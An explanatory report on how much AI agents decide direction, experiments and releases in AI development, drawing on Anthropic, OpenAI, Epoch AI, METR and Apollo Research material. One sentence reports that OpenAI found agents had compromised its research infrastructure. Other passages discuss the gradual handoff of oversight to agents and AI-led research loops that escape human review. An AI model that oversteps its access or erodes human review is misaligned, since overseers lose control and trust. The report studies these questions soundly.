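# How far AI agents set research direction and make high-level decisions in AI development

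## The decisions involved in building an AI model

AI research and development (AI R&D) is the work of building and improving AI systems, including research on how to make them safe. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which build some of the most capable models, now do a large part of this work with AI agents, which are existing models that write code and run experiments used to develop the next ones. The companies say that people still make the larger choices, such as which research questions to pursue, how to divide computing power, and when to release a finished model to the public. It is much harder to establish how far agents have begun to make these choices than to count the code they write, and the answer depends heavily on the choice in question.

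An agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a computing cluster. The model is a large language model, the same kind that powers chatbots. Software gives the model a goal, such as finding out why a program crashes. The model writes a command, the software runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command, until the task is finished or the budget runs out. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's June 2026 account of how it uses its model Claude, reports that between 2023 and 2025 people at the company were still copying short snippets from a chatbot into their text editors, whereas agents now run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

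AI agents constantly make decisions in AI development, such as which file to open or which error message to investigate first. The significance of a decision depends on how much of the work it affects, so judging it requires some understanding of that work.

### From an idea to a release

A hypothetical team at an AI company has a model that solves 75% of the problems in a competition mathematics test, and the team wants to raise that to 80%.

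The usual description of what such a team does comes from interviews. In *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Their accounts fitted a feedback loop of hypothesis, experiment and result. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) roughly follows Owen and divides the loop into proposing and ranking ideas, designing experiments, running them, and analyzing the results.

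The mathematics team has several ideas for improving the model. It could add worked solutions to the training data. It could use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. It could also leave the training alone and let the model reason for longer before answering. One member suspects that the model already knows enough mathematics and only makes arithmetic mistakes. The team cannot try everything, so it has to rank these ideas. Owen distinguishes high-level planning, which is largely intuition about promising directions, from detailed planning, which turns a direction into particular experiments. In research groups, this division overlaps with the one between senior advisers and their juniors.

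Suppose the team ranks the worked solutions first. It then has to design an experiment that could show the idea doesn't work. One of Owen's participants described setting up an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, so that the result would distinguish between competing hypotheses. The team might train two small copies of the model with equal computing power, one on the old data and one with the solutions mixed in, and then compare them on problems that neither copy has seen. To run the experiment, somebody has to collect the solutions, write the code and debug it.

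Running a small experiment may only require starting a program. A large one occupies many machines at once, so someone must reserve them, watch for failures and restart whatever stops. One participant kept a big spreadsheet of planned experiments and their time slots, while those who worked at small scale barely mentioned this stage. Chan and colleagues add that people who oversee large training runs depend on rules of thumb and improvised interventions.

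Researchers then have to interpret the results. If the copy that trained on worked solutions scores four points higher, it may be better at mathematics, or the new data may have included some of the test problems. A failure is just as hard to interpret, because a bad idea and a bug in the code can produce the same low score. Another of Owen's participants worried that when an agent reports that a method from a paper failed, the researcher might not know whether the method does not work or the agent made a mistake.

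Researchers do not go through these stages in a neat order. When they find a bug or a strange result, they start a smaller loop within the larger one, forming hypotheses about the cause and running experiments to test them. Sometimes this also reveals something about the original problem.

Two steps remain between a good result on a small model and a product. First, the team has to use its recipe to train a full-size model, which takes far more computing power. The small experiment is an uncertain guide to the result, since some methods work only at large scale. Second, the company has to release the model. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which catalogues over sixty research tasks and rates each on a six-step scale of automation, puts both training runs and public deployment in a category called "Run". That category covers monitoring runs, keeping the hardware working, and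 keeping the service to users stable. All of this work begins after someone has decided to start the training run or release the model, and a catalogue of labor can easily omit that decision.

### Four kinds of decision

It helps to sort the team's decisions by reach, meaning how much later work each one commits the team to and how many people it affects.

| Kind of decision | In the mathematics team | Cost of a bad choice |
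|---|---|---|
| How to carry out a task | How to write the filter that removes duplicate problems from the new data | Usually an afternoon of debugging |
| Which experiment comes next | After a weak result, whether to try more worked solutions or switch to reinforcement learning | Some days of work and computing time |
| What the research agenda and compute budget are | Whether mathematics deserves the next quarter at all, and how many of the company's chips it gets | Months of a group's effort, plus whatever the other projects could have done with the chips |
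| Whether to train, deploy or accept a risk | Whether to put the recipe into the next full-size training run, and whether to release the model if a safety test came back unclear | A very large bill, or harm to people outside the company |

Direction-setting consists of choosing experiments and setting the agenda. Authorization means approving a large training run, a release or a risk. Review means checking work that an agent or a person has already done, and it can accompany any of these decisions.

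Anthropic describes how its employees' tasks become more open-ended with experience. A newcomer is asked to fix a broken export button. Someone with more experience is told that the network slows down under heavy load and has to work out how to investigate it. The most senior people ask what the team should build next quarter. The progression ends with setting the agenda and does not include authorization, which seems right. Authorization comes with a person's position rather than from skill at choosing problems, and the person who holds it is accountable for the outcome.

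One of Owen's participants imagined a situation similar to the invented team's, in which he would tell an agent that a score of 75% was unacceptable and that it had to work out how to reach 80%. He expected such tasks to become much more common, and also to be harder to automate. With an instruction like this, the agent chooses the method and the experiments, but a person has still set the agenda by deciding that this score matters and that 80% is the target.

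However, an implementation choice can also settle a higher-level decision. Suppose an agent writes the filter for duplicate problems and sets it too loosely. Test problems stay in the training data, so the four-point gain is an illusion, and the team uses its share of the next large run on a recipe that does nothing. Nobody asked the agent to decide what to scale up, but its choice of filter determined the outcome. The participant who most doubted the value of automating implementation made a similar point. He held that writing the code oneself, and "seeing all the decisions you have to make", was part of doing good research on anything new. Even if he was too pessimistic about agents, people who delegate implementation also delegate some of the decisions.

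The interviews date from 2024 and show how the work was divided before agents could do much of it. Six of the eight participants stressed that planning and forming hypotheses were extremely important to a project, though their descriptions suggested that these took little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. One estimated that debugging, broadly defined, took about 70% of his coding time. Another said that an agent able to implement and run well-defined experiments would automate 60% of his time, while a third estimated the saving at hours or days in a project of several months. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), a shorter account of the same interviews, describes forming hypotheses as fast, implementation as time-consuming, and both as crucial.

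These interviews are thin evidence of how long planning takes, because only eight people talked for an hour each, half of them had no experience of developing large models, and nobody tracked anyone's time. Owen also notes that planning overlaps with reading and designing experiments, which makes its length hard to measure. But the participants' reason for considering planning important does not depend on how long it takes. One of them said that choosing a topic has "such high leverage", because a team that picks an unimportant question carries that choice through the whole project, however well it writes the code.

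All eight expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, and only two thought agents would write and run experiments from plain-language instructions by the end of that period. Agents have since taken over much of the implementation. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase.

Hours worked and lines written are therefore poor measures of who makes the decisions. If the mathematics team used to spend 90 of every 100 hours on implementation, and agents now do all 90, then agents do 90% of the work but may have had no part in setting its direction. An agent that only spent ten minutes choosing the topic would account for almost none of the work by either measure, even though everything else depended on its choice.

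### Capability, reliance and authority

People who ask whether AI "decides" something in AI development may be asking about capability, reliance or authority. For example, the lead of the mathematics team picks the next experiment each morning. Capability is whether an agent could pick it as well as she does, which tests can answer. Reliance is whether she actually leaves the choice to an agent, which can be found out by looking at how the team works. Authority is who is entitled to make the choice, which is set by the company's rules.

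The answers can differ. An agent might be better than the lead at choosing experiments, even though she never asks for its opinion. Or she might be so short of time that she runs whatever the agent ranks highest without reading its reasons, even though the rules still name her as the person who decides (economists call this a gap between formal and real authority). The company could also allow agents to start any experiment below a certain cost, only for its researchers not to use the permission. Owen's participants gave plausible reasons why that might happen. Four pointed out that someone has to check an unreliable agent's work, which can take up the time saved. Three thought that agents might need a lot of computing power, which a laboratory might prefer to use for experiments and larger models.

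Chan and colleagues propose separate measures of what AI could automate (tests of AI systems, as an early sign), how it is used in practice (staff surveys, records of researchers' time and data on AI use in high-stakes decisions) and what it is permitted to do (lists of permissions). Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga draw a similar distinction for work in general. They classify tasks from 923 occupations, rating separately how hard each task is to think through, how hard it is to deploy AI for it, and how far regulation restricts that deployment. For AI research, Chan and colleagues observe that existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and provide much less evidence about AI's ability to generate and rank research ideas, the work that sets research direction.

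Company statements about AI decision-making can concern either how well a model makes decisions or who makes them. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that large performance gaps persist in Claude's judgment when choosing goals, which is a claim about capability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people at the company still choose its priorities and which ideas and results to follow up, and decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. This is a claim about who decides, and it leaves open how closely those people follow any rankings or summaries that agents prepare for them. Either claim could stop being true while the other remained true. For example, Claude could become an excellent judge of research goals while people at Anthropic continued to choose them.

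There is less evidence from outside the companies on how much they rely on AI. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' summary, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (November 2026), METR found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the speed-up comes from their using AI models as research assistants, with some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. METR's findings deserve more weight than a company's description of itself, because METR saw material that Anthropic does not publish. However, readers cannot retrace METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found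 most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

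## The share of AI research that AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D, up from under 1% in February. Few published figures come as close to measuring how much of this work a developer leaves to its agents. "Leads" is one level on a scale, and at that level people still supervise the work and approve the result, so the figure is easy to misread as the share of research whose direction Claude decides. Interpreting the 26% as evidence about decision-making requires looking at the scale, the list of tasks that accompanied it, and how Anthropic calculated the percentage from its internal records.

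### The six automation levels

Denain, Kwon and Ho proposed the scale in June 2026 as part of Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks. It describes how far AI has automated a single task, from automation level 0 (AL0), where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does all of it. The examples in the right-hand column all use the same task for the mathematics team from the previous section, which is to find out whether worked solutions in the training data improve the model's score.

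| Level | What it means | In the mathematics team |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | A researcher writes the code, trains both small copies of the model and compares them alone |
| AL1, marginal | AI is handy now and then for looking something up or polishing text, and the work goes on as before | She asks a chatbot what a error message means |
| AL2, assists | AI makes parts of the task noticeably faster or better, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI drafts the training script and she reads every line |
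| AL3, collaborates | AI does large pieces under close direction, while a person makes the choices and joins the pieces together | An agent writes the code and trains both copies, after she has chosen the data, the settings and the test |
| AL4, leads | AI does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks whether the solutions help, and gets back a finished comparison to accept or return |
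| AL5, autonomous | AI does the task from end to end with little or no human involvement | The agent makes the comparison and acts on the result, and nobody looks |

The step from AL3 to AL4 greatly changes who decides. At AL3, the researcher picks the test problems, notices that one copy has trained on slightly more data than the other, and orders a rerun. At AL4, the agent makes those choices, and the researcher learns about them only if she reads its work closely. She still sets the question at the start and gives approval at the end.

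The significance of a level depends on the task. Having an agent remove duplicate problems from a dataset at AL4 is convenient, though a careless filter can cause harm later. An agent choosing the next experiment at AL4 would read the results, decide what to run and present its choice to a person, who would agree or object. Both tasks would count as "AI leads", but only choosing the experiment involves setting research direction.

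### Which decisions are on the task list

Economists who study automation usually break jobs into tasks with O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 occupations in the United States. Its closest match to a researcher at an AI company is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. The first is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". That could describe almost anything such a researcher does, so a single automation level for it would be meaningless.

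Epoch AI's researchers therefore wrote their own list, drawing on earlier literature and brainstorming. Its six categories follow the research cycle, and each divides into subcategories and then into individual tasks. The researchers listed two parts of a task separately if AI would plausibly automate them at very different times. They also divided tasks more finely where the work calls for research judgment, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular recipe for post-training (the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text). Separate entries are useful here because people disagree about how soon AI will be good at such choices.

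The list thus includes some of the choices made before a large run, as well as the work of keeping it going. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examined the list in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. They found that the list covers which experiment to run next, whether to commit a lot of computing power to scaling up a project, and what to ship into the mainline model, the version that a company keeps building on. It leaves out safety-critical decisions, they found, such as whether to relax the monitoring of AI agents. Even if every task on the list reached AL4, the ratings would not show who makes those safety-critical decisions.

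The list's compilers estimated the accompanying levels themselves and describe the estimates as quite subjective. They also say that a list of what human researchers do may fit AI researchers badly. An agent might never need to write a memo of key takeaways if it can pass information to other agents in other ways, and future systems might make progress through methods unlike any in present research. The share of listed tasks that AI performs could then stay low even if AI did most of the work that mattered.

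They hoped others would find firmer ways to assign the levels, and suggested that companies sort their internal records of AI use into types such as "deciding what experiment to run next". OpenAI and Anthropic soon took up the framework. OpenAI uses the task list to report how often its agents succeed in each category, without giving automation levels. Anthropic uses the levels to estimate how much of its research is done by AI.

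### From internal records to 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies regularly publish how much of their AI R&D is done by AI, how well people can oversee their agents, and how they divide their computing power. Anthropic has built a prototype of the first measure, which it calls the R&D Automation Index.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined records of past work, including Slack messages and other internal documentation. This is more reliable in one respect than asking employees, who tend to overestimate their own contributions and forget what they delegated. But the records are uneven, because agents log every command they run, while researchers can reject a bad idea without writing anything down. Planning is the work most likely to be missing, since it takes little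 dedicated time, as Owen's interviews suggested, and much of it happens in conversation. The records can also overstate the human role. If an agent proposes a plan and a researcher types "sounds good", the record shows her making a decision that she may hardly have thought about.

Turning such records into a share also requires a choice of weights. Suppose that in one week AI leads nine bug fixes, each of which would have taken a person 20 minutes, while a researcher spends 16 hours on a single difficult investigation. AI's share is 90% if every task counts equally, or about 16% (3 hours out of 19) if tasks are weighted by the time people would have needed, and both figures are correct. The way a list divides the work also affects the result. If an index counts tasks equally and lists coding as ten tasks but choosing experiments as one, coding gets ten times the weight. Business Today's *Anthropic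 says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&amp;D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges no standard method exists, so a 26% figure from another company could measure something quite different.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The obvious practical reason is that no group of employees could read the records of a company where about 30,000 agents are working at any one time. This means Claude helps judge how much Claude did, and Anthropic lists the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the difficulties.

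In August 2026, Claude led 26% of the research work at Anthropic. It was not fully autonomous in any subset of the work that Anthropic measured. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or above, so at least 64% was at AL3, where a person still makes the choices as the task goes along. In the typical piece of research that month, AI did a large part of the work under close direction.

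The headline share also depends on the boundary between AL3 and AL4, which is blurry. A rater who sees only the messages may find it hard to tell "close direction" from "supervision". Suppose the measured shares are 64% for AL3 and 26% for AL4. If Claude wrongly rated one in ten AL3 tasks as AL4, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19%. If it instead wrongly rated one in ten AL4 tasks as AL3, the true share would be about 29%. The first error changes the share more because much more of the work is in AL3.

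Errors of that size could not produce the whole rise since February. For errors to account for all of the 26%, Claude would have had to misplace nearly three in ten AL3 tasks in August after making almost no such mistakes in February. This could plausibly happen only if the rater changed. A newer version of Claude might read the same messages differently, and the trend would then partly reflect the difference between versions. Having one version rate both months would solve this. It would also help if people rated a random sample without seeing Claude's answers, particularly near the boundary, and published how often they disagreed.

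Anthropic released the figures before outside checking had begun. The company said it would embed evaluators from several independent organizations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk-assessment teams, and have them monitor metrics like these.

For now, the best outside evidence comes from METR's investigation in the autumn. According to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (post reproduced in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That fits the absence of any fully autonomous subset. It is a weaker test of the 26%, because a task that Claude completes and a person then approves is not one that Claude has done on its own.

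### Whether 26% means that AI makes the high-level decisions

Pistillo and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion. In their opening summary, they take the rise from under 1% to 26% to mean that companies are increasingly handing over important high-level decisions, including safety assessments and deployment decisions. They use "Handoff" to mean the gradual delegation of all AI R&D to agents, until no person directs, carries out, reviews or authorizes any of it.

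The index does not show that authorization has passed to an agent, because at AL4 a person approves the output. Even if a release decision were among the tasks that Claude "leads", somebody at Anthropic would still have to approve it. The 26% could also consist entirely of writing code, running experiments and repairing crashed jobs. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that the task list behind the levels leaves out safety-critical decisions, so a rising share of the listed tasks is poor evidence about who makes those decisions.

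The body of their report is also more careful than its summary, which gives the impression that companies are already delegating high-level decisions to AI. The body describes decision-making as the least advanced part of the process, behind both doing and reviewing the work. People still set the higher-level directions, and senior staff such as chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. The report forecasts that companies "may soon begin" to delegate such decisions, and it presents the 26% as one of several early signs.

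A more modest version of Pistillo and colleagues' argument holds up. They suggest that at AL4 people plausibly no longer have to make the granular decisions involved in reaching a goal. If so, the index records a transfer of decisions to AI, mostly about how to carry out a task, such as how to write a filter or when to repeat a run. AI may also have taken over some choices about which experiment to run next. Another early sign they cite is an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and, in the company's words, direction-setting was "the only meaningful role a human played". By Anthropic's usage, a person still set the project's direction, but Pistillo and colleagues count the choice of experiments as part of direction-setting, so by their usage the agents did some of it.

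The index could even understate how much decision-making has shifted to AI agents. It counts a task as AL4 whether the researcher examines an agent's recommendation closely before accepting it or, like the hurried team lead in the previous section, approves whatever the agent recommends.

### What a company-wide average can hide

The 26% is an average over everything that Anthropic measured, and very different companies can have the same average. For example, a hypothetical company might have four lines of research, such as mathematics, coding, image understanding and safety testing. Each line has ten tasks of equal weight, from proposing an idea to choosing what to try after the latest result. If AI leads ten of the forty tasks, the company reports 25%.

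| Line of research | AI-led tasks, spread out | AI-led tasks, concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Coding | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Image understanding | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Safety testing | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Whole company | 10 of 40 (25%) | 10 of 40 (25%) |

When AI-led tasks are spread across many lines of research, people do most of the work in each line. An agent may run the mathematics experiments, but a researcher designs them, reads the results and picks the next one. If the agent makes a systematic mistake, a person working on the same problem by hand may notice it.

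When the AI-led tasks are concentrated, AI leads every step of the mathematics research. One agent proposes an idea, others test it and interpret the results, and their interpretation determines the next proposal. This closed AI-led loop is not fully autonomous, because at AL4 a person still approves each step, but that person knows the research only through what the agents show them. An early error, such as test problems left in the training data, can shape all the later choices in that line of research because nobody has worked closely enough with the data to notice it. Pistillo and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that the levels Anthropic has published are aggregate shares, which can conceal such loops.

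A breakdown by type of task may not distinguish the two companies. Suppose that in the spread-out company AI leads in proposing ideas only in mathematics, in writing code only in image understanding, in analyzing results only in safety testing, and so on, with each of the ten types of task AI-led in exactly one line of research. In the concentrated company, each type is also AI-led in exactly one line, but that line is always mathematics. Both companies would report 25% for every type of task. Finding a closed loop requires following each line of research from beginning to end, so Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies flag any line in which AI leads every task.

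The average also doesn't show whether AI sets research direction. Suppose one task in each of the invented company's four lines is choosing the next experiment. AI could lead all four of these tasks and six others, or none of them and ten coding and monitoring tasks. The total is 25% in both cases. Anthropic's 26% has the same uncertainty, which would remain even if every rating behind the figure were perfect.

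In a company with 200 equal lines of research, one closed loop would add only half a percentage point to the total, so a figure under 1%, like February's, could not have ruled one out. Whether such a loop would matter depends on what its agents work on. Agents that endlessly tune code to run faster on a particular chip can do limited harm, but agents that decide how to test the next model for safety could affect every model after it. These problems could soon concern companies other than Anthropic, since California's Government Operations Agency has recommended making this kind of reporting mandatory.

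### Ratings from people who built a model

One team has published separate ratings for each kind of work. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes how researchers at the Zhongguancun Academy and the Zhongguancun Institute of Artificial Intelligence in China trained an open model for mathematics and web research. The model has about 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. Each researcher directed groups of agents, from data preparation to deployment. The agents shared a store of tested scripts, workflows and debugging experience, so each researcher's agents could use what the others' agents had learned.

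Nine of the main contributors then each rated how autonomous the agents had been in 11 categories of work. Experimentation and deployment reached L4. The design of the model's architecture and of its learning algorithms was at L2, and the team describes both as more dependent on human judgment and direction. The team's scale has five levels and Epoch AI's has six, so L4 here is not the same as AL4. The ratings also aren't comparable with Anthropic's percentages. On the team's scale, agents had the most freedom in running experiments and the least in deciding what sort of model to build.

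Two episodes from the project suggest a reason. After the team resumed a training job, its speed gradually fell from 585 to 554 trillion operations per second on each chip. Freeing some memory helped a little. Clearing memory every 100 steps brought the speed back to 585, and the team adopted that fix. A person or an agent can solve a problem like this by trying one remedy after another, because everyone agrees on the target number and can tell at once whether a remedy has worked.

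For the architecture, the team compared six ways of arranging the model's attention, which relates each word to others in the text. In some of them, most layers are local, covering only nearby words, and a few are full, covering the whole text. Three local layers for every full one gave the lowest error, 1.92. Five local layers for every full one gave an error of 1.93 and the fastest training of the six. The team chose the faster design, which was probably right for a model meant to process long documents efficiently. The measurements alone were not enough to decide this, because someone had to judge that the extra speed was worth more than a hundredth of a point of error, and that depends on what the model is for.

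These are self-assessments by nine people on one small project, and they may have overrated their own judgment when they ranked design lowest. Their evidence is stronger than Anthropic's in one respect, because the raters took part in the work and knew which ideas came from an agent and which from a colleague, even if no one had recorded it. The high rating for deployment covers the work of putting a model into service, not the decision to release it.

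## What agents are given to do inside AI companies

The ZGCM-1 team asked its own members how autonomous their agents had been. OpenAI has instead measured how long agents run inside the company, what staff ask them to do and how often the agents finish the job. It published the first measurements in *Research acceleration* in September 2026 and a second set in *The jagged frontier* in November. Together they show fairly well which kinds of work OpenAI's researchers hand over to agents, and they contain some evidence about where the company's main ideas come from.

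### How long agents run

OpenAI measures agent time in agent-workdays, where one agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Until June 2026, agents across the research organization ran for fewer hours than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. In November it used 5.7, the figure Pistillo and colleagues cite.

That ratio measures how long agents run, so it doesn't show how much direction people gave them or whether their work was useful. If someone on the mathematics team runs four agents from eight in the evening to eight the next morning, the agents run for 48 hours in total, or six agent-workdays. The total is the same whether she wrote each agent a careful page of instructions or just typed "find out why the score dropped". It is also the same whether the agents made a discovery or spent the night on a wrong theory.

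The number of agents running at once is a better clue to how closely people supervise them. According to a Russian news article on the November report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and more than a tenth were running at least 16. OpenAI's September count included subagents, which are agents started by other agents. A researcher with 16 agents is unlikely to check everything they do, and some of them may exist only because another agent decided to split up its task.

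Agent use is very uneven. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, so the heaviest users may not be the people who choose research questions.

### What counts as a success

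OpenAI has an AI agent classify past sessions to find out whether agents do what researchers ask. The sampled requests are ones that staff actually made, which is an advantage over a benchmark. For each request, the classifier estimates how long the task would have taken a person and looks for evidence of what really happened, called the "ground truth" outcome. In the September analysis, OpenAI left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

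For instance, a researcher might ask an agent to work out why a training job keeps crashing. The classifier might estimate that this would take a person three hours, then check whether the job ran properly afterward. If it did, the session counts as a success in the two-to-four-hour group. If the researcher abandoned the project that afternoon, the classifier may find no outcome, and the session is left out of the results.

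That exclusion matters a great deal for direction-setting, because advice about which direction to pursue will often have no ground truth. When a researcher asks an agent which of three ideas deserves the next month and then pursues one, nobody learns how the other two would have turned out. The success rates therefore mostly cover work whose result somebody can check, and they could stay the same even if agents became much better or worse at choosing directions.

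OpenAI estimates that from March to October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that the tasks may have changed as well as the agents. For example, if agents always succeed at 80% of monitoring tasks and 25% of difficult coding tasks, and monitoring grows from a fifth of the requests to half, overall success rises from 36% to about 53% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in the tasks can also hide improvement, because people who trust an agent more will give it harder work.

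The November rates also aren't a continuation of the September ones, because in September a task could count as a success even if a person had helped. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months had needed at least one intervention. For example, if 60 out of 100 tasks succeed and 35 of those needed help, agents completed only 25 unaided.

How much researchers can leave to an agent depends on how often they will accept failure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He puts it at about nine minutes of human work at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. These are minutes of an expert's time. METR's benchmark uses the times of generally skilled programmers, who may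 take up to ten times as long, so 16 minutes at OpenAI could correspond to more than two and a half hours on METR's scale. That difference is still too small to explain the gap of more than thirtyfold that Naam finds between benchmark forecasts and real use.

If he is roughly right, people stay involved in longer tasks partly because agents often fail at them. More reliable agents would reduce that involvement even if OpenAI changed no rules.

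### What agents finish and what they don't

Success varies widely by type of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines OpenAI's summary of the November results with two more figures from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
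| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run compares incoming measurements with expected values and reports anything abnormal. Inference and serving software runs the finished model and delivers its answers to users. It has to be both correct and fast across many machines, so there are more ways to get it wrong. In this list, launching a run means starting an already approved job on the cluster.

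Agents with a 25% success rate can still be useful for the work at the bottom of the table. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort*, OpenAI credits its model GPT-5.6 Sol with helping to improve its serving software and cut the total cost of serving by 20%. Engineers can measure whether new serving code is faster, so they can discard three bad attempts and keep the fourth. Trial and error works much less well for choosing a research direction, where each attempt may take a month.

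The 29% success rate for environments matters more to who decides. An environment is a set of practice problems for reinforcement learning and a way to score the model's attempts. If an agent builds a mathematics environment that scores only the final answer, it has in effect decided that the model's reasoning doesn't need to be sound. Like the loose filter that left test problems in the training data, this would be an implementation choice that settles a larger question. At a 29% success rate, researchers presumably still redo or correct most environments themselves. They would have much less reason to check the agent's work if the rate approached the one for monitoring.

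### Where the ideas come from

For its September report, OpenAI also sorted everything its agents wrote into Epoch AI's six categories of research work. The first category, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. In January, code for research and infrastructure was the largest part of the output. By August every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning was still what OpenAI calls a "minimal fraction" of the total.

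OpenAI measures that fraction in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Like hours worked or lines of code, tokens measure the amount of work, not its importance. Researchers are evidently not asking agents for research plans on a large scale, but a few short recommendations could still have a good deal of influence.

OpenAI took a more direct approach and asked staff where the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, and the later GPT-6.2 Astra had come from. According to the summary in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI*, these ideas still came mostly from people. Researchers in post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas, although models had helped carry them out. Those in pre-training, the initial learning from a large body of text, said they had worked out some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas.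 Staff also thought they were still better than AI at picking promising directions, though one pre-training specialist was not at all confident that this would last.

Like other self-reports, these answers probably lean toward crediting people, which makes the pre-training exception more interesting. It is small, and having an idea is different from deciding to pursue it, but the exception suggests that an agent made at least one important suggestion that people then took up.

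OpenAI says that its people also decide when to scale up, pause or release a system. It made several such decisions last summer. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 7 it further restricted work on Astra because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI reports that in the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analyzed, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

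The company imposed the restriction from the top, and within a week researchers had found other uses for most of the chips. Allocating compute involves many decisions at different levels. OpenAI's statement that people set its priorities is quite convincing for a restriction like this one, which was a deliberate response to a crisis. It is less informative about the hundreds of smaller choices that put the chips back to use, any of which a researcher might have made with an agent's advice.

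OpenAI's agenda also shifted toward safety and alignment. The workweeks it documented in those areas rose by 77% between January and September, as new staff joined and existing researchers moved over, and grew markedly faster after the July incident.

### From research intern to automated researcher

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal from the previous autumn of building an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which it describes as working "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment. Business Report's *OpenAI’s AI agents are now outworking humans*, which draws on reporting by Fortune, adds that the automated researcher would generate research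 questions and run experiments with less supervision than the intern needs.

The important difference between an intern and an automated researcher is who turns a vague problem into a well-defined one. The mathematics team could tell an intern to train two copies of the model, with and without the worked solutions, and compare them. An automated researcher could start from "make the model better at mathematics". It might conclude that the training data was fine, that most of the errors were arithmetic slips, and that the team should change something else. People would still have set the goal, but AI would lead in choosing which questions to ask and which experiments to run, and in running them.

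OpenAI defines the intern by what it can do and gives no success rate. In October, agents completed about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own, and tasks that take days are presumably harder. OpenAI could therefore reach the milestone while researchers still had to fix or redo much of the longer work.

The 2028 goal likewise concerns capability rather than authority. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement (RSI), the process in which AI speeds up the development of later AI. In November it added that its reporting should not be taken as an intention to pursue full RSI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, notes that around the time of the September report, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. OpenAI is working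 toward a system that could take over much of its direction-setting, but it has not said how much of that work it will allow the system to do.

### Agents waiting for people at Anthropic

Anthropic's *How Employment Is Changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon, Massenkoff and McCrory, October 2026) uses internal company data and 17 interviews to examine the same change from the side of its employees. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents' working hours passed those of people in March 2026, and by August the agents that employees directed interactively were working six times as many hours as the employees. That is close to OpenAI's figure of 5.7, though the two companies may not count agent time in the same way.

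In these interactive sessions, Claude spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Pistillo and colleagues take this as a sign that companies will next automate the steps that people still do, since the gains from automating those steps grow once most of the research is automated. There is clearly some pressure to do so, as one engineer described facing "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention".

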